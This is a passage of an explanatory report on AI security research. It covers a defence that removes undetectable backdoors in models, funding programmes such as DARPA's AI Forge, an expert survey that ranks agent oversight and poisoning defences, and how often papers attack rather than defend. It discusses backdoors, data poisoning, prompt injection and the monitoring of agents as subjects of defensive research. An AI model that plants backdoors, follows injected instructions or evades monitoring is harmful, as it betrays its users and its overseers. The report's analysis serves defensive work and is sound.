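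The attacker in the one-layer case needs to control the random numbers, so a client could supply them and demand a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model exactly as agreed. Such proofs currently take much more computing than the training itself. They also don't help a client who is paying for the company's expertise and so can't specify the training in advance.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

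*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors, without looking for them. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there weren't any. For some tasks, the defence can work out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs that the attacker couldn't have prepared for.

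Suppose a model sets a price from a single number $x$, and the true rule is known to be a straight line. An attacker has planted a backdoor at $x = 50$, where the model gives a price of 0. The defender queries the model only at $x = 10$ and $x = 20$, and gets prices of 32 and 62. The line therefore rises by 3 per unit, so the price at $x = 50$ should be 152.

The defender can't be sure that the answers at 10 and 20 are correct. But if the model is wrong on only 1% of inputs and the defender picks both points at random, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2%. The defender repeats this with 21 pairs and takes the median price. The median can be badly wrong only if at least 11 pairs include a wrong answer, and the chance of that is below one in ten trillion.

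When an input consists of many numbers, the method draws a random line through the suspicious input and picks two points on it so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. The number of queries doesn't grow with the input's length $n$, and the defender needs no new labelled data, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to $n$. However, the basic version can multiply small errors in the model's answers by $20n$, so for inputs of 100 numbers, the model has to be 2,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the defender needs the final answer to be.

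The defence requires a good deal of the task:

- The true answers must be close to a simple rule of a known type. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for straight-line rules, for polynomials, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.
- The defender must know how inputs are distributed. The proofs assume that they are spread evenly over the set of possible inputs.
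- The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The attacker may control the model but not the true answers.

No similar defense can work for every task. If a separate coin toss decided the right answer to each input, a defender could infer nothing about one answer from the others, and with only query access could do no better than learn from fresh examples. Real tasks have more structure, but nobody has a rule for road signs or conversation that links the right answer for one input to the right answers for random others.

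## Which research directions are being pursued, and by whom?

In 2019 US officials mostly wanted to understand attacks on machine learning. By 2026 they took many of these attacks for granted and wanted systems that keep working despite them. Governments, companies and charities now fund several research programmes in this area. The people running them agree that agents and measurement matter, but disagree about whether to strengthen the model or limit what it can do, and whether to aim for proofs.

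### What officials called unknown in 2019

The National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) made AI one of six priorities. The council knew of poisoned datasets, backdoors, inputs crafted to be misclassified, and attacks that extract information about a model or its training data, but it considered the "vulnerability surface" of machine learning "not yet well understood".

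The plan's research goals therefore included tools for understanding attacks and defences, mathematical methods for verifying robustness during training and use, and cryptography to stop anyone tampering with stored training data. The National Science and Technology Council also wanted researchers to simulate attackers and defenders, hoping to avoid "endless attack-defense cycles". That hope now looks optimistic, since researchers have spent much of the time since then breaking one another's defences.

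The same year, DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which paid for theory, new defences and ways of testing them. It produced useful testing software, including a testbed called Armory, but no general defence. DARPA's current SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a team, with its own tools, to attack AI-enabled military systems and find out how they would fail in the field.

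### AI Forge's five challenges

DARPA developed a newer programme, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Its June 2026 report draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than fifteen government agencies. DARPA sets five challenges in adversarial robustness:

| Challenge | What DARPA asks for | What would count as progress |
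|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Training that tolerates poison, limits on the influence of suspect data, and tests for a backdoor's effects | Developers can manage the risk without having to find every poisoned file |
| Adaptive adversaries | Models of long, multi-step attacks, and defences that detect probing and respond during use | Attacks by other AI systems become more expensive, and the defended system stays usable |
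| Multi-agent systems | Protocols that work when some agents are hostile, and ways to detect and isolate those agents | The group still does its main job, and an attacker can't steer it into a catastrophe |
| Continual learning | Ways to tell real change from injected data, and to remove bad examples without full retraining | A system adapts for years without picking up new weaknesses |
| Credible measurement | Shared definitions of attacks, common metrics, and realistic, repeatable tests | Officials can rely on the results when they decide whether to certify a system |

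The 2019 plan's goals for AI don't mention groups of agents or systems that learn continuously. For training data, it aimed to protect stored files from tampering, not to cope with files that were harmful from the start. Both lists include measurement, but the 2019 goal concerned metrics for AI tools used in cybersecurity.

DARPA doesn't attach a number to any of the five challenges, so it could be hard to agree on whether a project has succeeded. The challenge on adaptive adversaries would be fairly easy to make precise, because a tester can estimate what an attack costs. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. With probability $d$, the attempt also leads the operator to close the attacker's account, and a new account costs $a$. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a first success is

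$$\frac{c + d\,a}{p} .$$

If each attempt costs 5 cents, 1% of attempts succeed and no accounts are closed, an attacker spends an average of $5 per success. If the operator closes the account after half of all attempts and a new one costs $20, the average rises to $1,005, even though the model is no harder to fool. This is a good reason to monitor how people use a system. It applies less well to prompt injection, because someone who hides instructions on a web page has no account to lose.

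The multi-agent challenge resembles an older problem in computer science. Since the early 1980s, researchers have known that a group of computers can reach agreement as long as fewer than a third of them send false messages, whatever those messages say. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three such computers. But this guarantee is of little use if one attack can compromise all ten, and agents built on the same model may well share a weakness. Even different models can fail together, as the three in *TriShieldRAG* did when they read the same false documents. Designers of a protocol for agents therefore need some reason to expect that most of the agents will resist any given attack.

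### Small projects on a short schedule

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. In the first round, AI Forge capped budgets at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. Each university could submit one proposal on one challenge. By August 2026, 129 institutions were taking part, but no projects were under way.

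Access to computing and leading models may matter to the universities as much as the money. Strong adaptive attacks on language models can take hundreds of queries per case, and a company may learn little about its own models from a defence tested only on a small one. AI Forge also wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so others can use and attack them.

A team can build and test a defence in one year, but it would have to use simulation to learn whether a continual learning system can survive several years of slow poisoning. Future rounds should come about every six months, so a team could apply again, but only if its work still fits the current challenges.

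By August AI Forge had a second list of challenges, with two on robustness instead of five. One is to keep a system doing its job against adversaries who adapt, and the other is to keep AI secure and available "through compromise and disruption". Training data, continual learning and multi-agent systems no longer have their own challenges, though projects on them could still fit. The new list puts more weight on recovery, which makes sense if some attacks will succeed.

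### Other agendas and funders

The National Academies are running a project, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, to identify gaps in knowledge and promising research on securing AI systems. NSF funded a workshop and an issue paper through a $250,000 *EAGER* award. At the workshop in April 2026, speakers from Microsoft, Meta, Qualcomm and elsewhere discussed infrastructure, benchmarks, agents and other subjects, according to D'Amico (2026) in *Securing AI Systems*. The National Academies still described the issue paper as in progress in August. A separate report they published in June covers the threats AI poses to computer systems in general, according to Galvin (2026) in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*.

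CAISI has concentrated on agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about securing them, with questions on threats, how to measure security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can reach. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* cites this request in its case for better agent security.

The research organisation RAND and the AI security company Irregular published a broader agenda, with advice from more than 20 experts. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* separates the most important work from the most cost-effective. The cost-effective work would supply basics that the field lacks, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. The most important work tends to require joint action by governments and companies, or deep technical research, such as making *confidential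 computing* widely usable. This technology uses hardware to protect data and programs from the owner of the machine they run on. It can help keep a model from being stolen or altered, but it does not protect against a hostile email that the model reads as ordinary input.

In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on mathematical guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. The European Union has supported ELSA, a network of research groups working on secure and safe AI. Philanthropists also fund some research, but the Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that they spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. Almost none of that dollar goes to work combining AI and cybersecurity. The $1 excludes what governments and AI companies spend on such research, so the total is higher. The Paris Peace Forum is organising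 a joint roadmap for public and private funders and planned to present the first results in November 2026.

### How experts rank the topics

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people and got answers from 53, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only the areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5. *Importance* meant how far they agreed that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of a disaster that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. *Tractability* meant how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score, and 76 areas had enough ratings to rank:

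| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 52 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
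| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| Robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

The classic robustness topics rank strikingly low, but only four people rated each of them. Poisoning is 15 places above jailbreaks and prompt injection, yet the two areas would have tied if one rater had given jailbreaks and prompt injection two more points for tractability. The order of topics in the middle of the ranking therefore means very little.

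The gap between multi-agent security and perturbations is harder to dismiss, because even if all four people who rated perturbations had given it one more point on both scales, it would have scored 17.0, still below multi-agent security. Robustness in computer vision, a major subject of early work, got too few ratings to be ranked.

The definition of importance also affects the results. Few prompt injections would kill 100 people or cost $10 billion, even if many emptied someone's bank account, so a funder worried about everyday fraud might rank the topics differently. The survey also closed in early 2025, when far fewer people were giving agents access to their email and files.

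Experts were less hopeful about some of the ordinary security work that protects AI systems. They gave access control and interface hardening one of the highest ratings for importance, 4.75, but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger, multi-year programmes. AI Forge's first-round cap was $1.5 million, less than a sixth of the sum the experts had in mind.

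### Harden the model or design around it?

Companies that sell language models work hard to make the model itself resist attack. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against an automated attacker, and Anthropic uses filters as well as training. CaMeL and FIDES instead use ordinary software to limit the consequences when an attacker does fool the model. DARPA's challenges include both approaches. RAND and Irregular focus more on engineering and institutions outside the model.

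The main disagreement is about how much useful work an agent can do within fixed limits. If people mostly want tasks that an agent can plan in advance, designing the system around the model will provide much of the protection they need. If they want an agent that can handle whatever it finds on a website, strict designs will block too much useful work, as CaMeL did on AgentDyn. In either case, hardening has to continue because some models, like the recruiter's, only make judgments.

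### Proofs or measured risk?

The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* for Safeguarded AI include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Engineers write a mathematical model of the part of the world where an AI will act and specify what must never happen there. The AI then proposes a plan, with a proof that the plan meets this specification. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects it if it is false.

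The proof is only as reliable as the mathematical model, though. Engineers can define an overload mathematically because they have equations for how current flows through a power network, but nobody has equations for an office inbox or a formal definition of a misleading summary.

The alternative is to attack a system as hard as possible and estimate how often it fails. This works for any system, but a better attacker can show that the estimate was too low. DARPA mostly uses this approach in its measurement challenge, although it seeks verifiable limits in its challenge on training data and provably secure protocols in its multi-agent challenge.

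Experts disagree sharply about the value of aiming for guarantees. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" had the widest spread of ratings of all the areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked. Its 12 tractability ratings averaged 3.33, with a variance of 2.97. An even split between 1s and 5s would have given a variance of about 4.4, so the raters were closer to forming two opposing groups than to disagreeing mildly.

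### Frontier models or simpler systems?

AI Forge offers universities access to the most advanced models, partly because military and intelligence agencies expect to use those models. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers study small, exact problems, where anyone can check whether a defence works. Work on simpler systems is also in practical demand. For example, the US Department of Energy is funding research on protecting AI in the electric grid, described in the University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026). This AI detects faults and classifies events, so engineers can often establish the right answer afterwards.

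Researchers are uncertain how much they can learn about large language models from simpler systems. Lessons about testing have carried over well, above all the need for adaptive attacks. Defences have carried over less well; adversarial training in particular works much better on images than on text. A funder who wants reliable knowledge soon has good reason to support work on simpler systems, but shouldn't expect it to produce a secure chatbot.

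### Are there too many attack papers?

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field rewards people for breaking AI systems more than for protecting them. To measure this, Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy, and found 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a second set of review articles, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

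The first figure depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified defences, cites 19 and 162. Adding up Zhang's counts for the separate reviews, so that a paper cited in two of them counts twice, gives these totals:

| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
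| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified defences | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

Still, attack papers outnumber defence papers in 12 of the 16 reviews by the counts in Zhang's table (the text gives 11), and the median ratio of attack to defence papers is about 1.8.

The average of 2.15 in the second set is too high for a different reason, because averaging ratios gives too much weight to surveys that cite more attacks than defences. If one survey cites 40 attack papers and 10 defence papers and another cites 10 and 40, their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average about 2.1, even though the totals are equal. The 15 surveys behind Zhang's average cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers in total, or 1.68 to 1. The average leaves out a survey on making models forget data, which cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it lowers the ratio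 to 1.45 to 1.

Many of these articles are about stealing data or models, which is a different problem. The four surveys on language models are closer to the subject, and they cite 156 attacks and 86 defences, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The counts support a moderate lean towards attacks in the literature that these reviews cover. They don't establish the size of that lean across the whole field, because Zhang counted only what reviewers chose to cite.

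The claim about incentives is harder to support with counts. The sample contains 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security conferences and journals, while AI venues are nearly balanced, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. Four leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, lean towards defence, but computer vision conferences, which Zhang also counts as AI venues, lean strongly towards attacks. This suggests that habits differ between research communities, not that the whole field has one set of incentives.

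Attack papers may also be more common because attacks are easier than defences. To tell this apart from a preference among reviewers, we would need to know how many papers of each kind researchers submit and how many reviewers accept. The labels "attack" and "defence" also don't reliably show who benefits from a paper. The paper in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences would presumably count as an attack paper, but anyone choosing a defence needs its results.

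Zhang doesn't propose specific remedies and leaves the design of better incentives to future work, but does call for more investment in engineering, benchmark maintenance, and ways for companies to share what they learn about defending their systems. Making it easier to publish defences would probably backfire, because many published ones have failed under stronger tests. It would be safer to give researchers credit for finding the limits of their own defences, as Mohanty and colleagues did when they published an attack that defeated *TriShieldRAG*.
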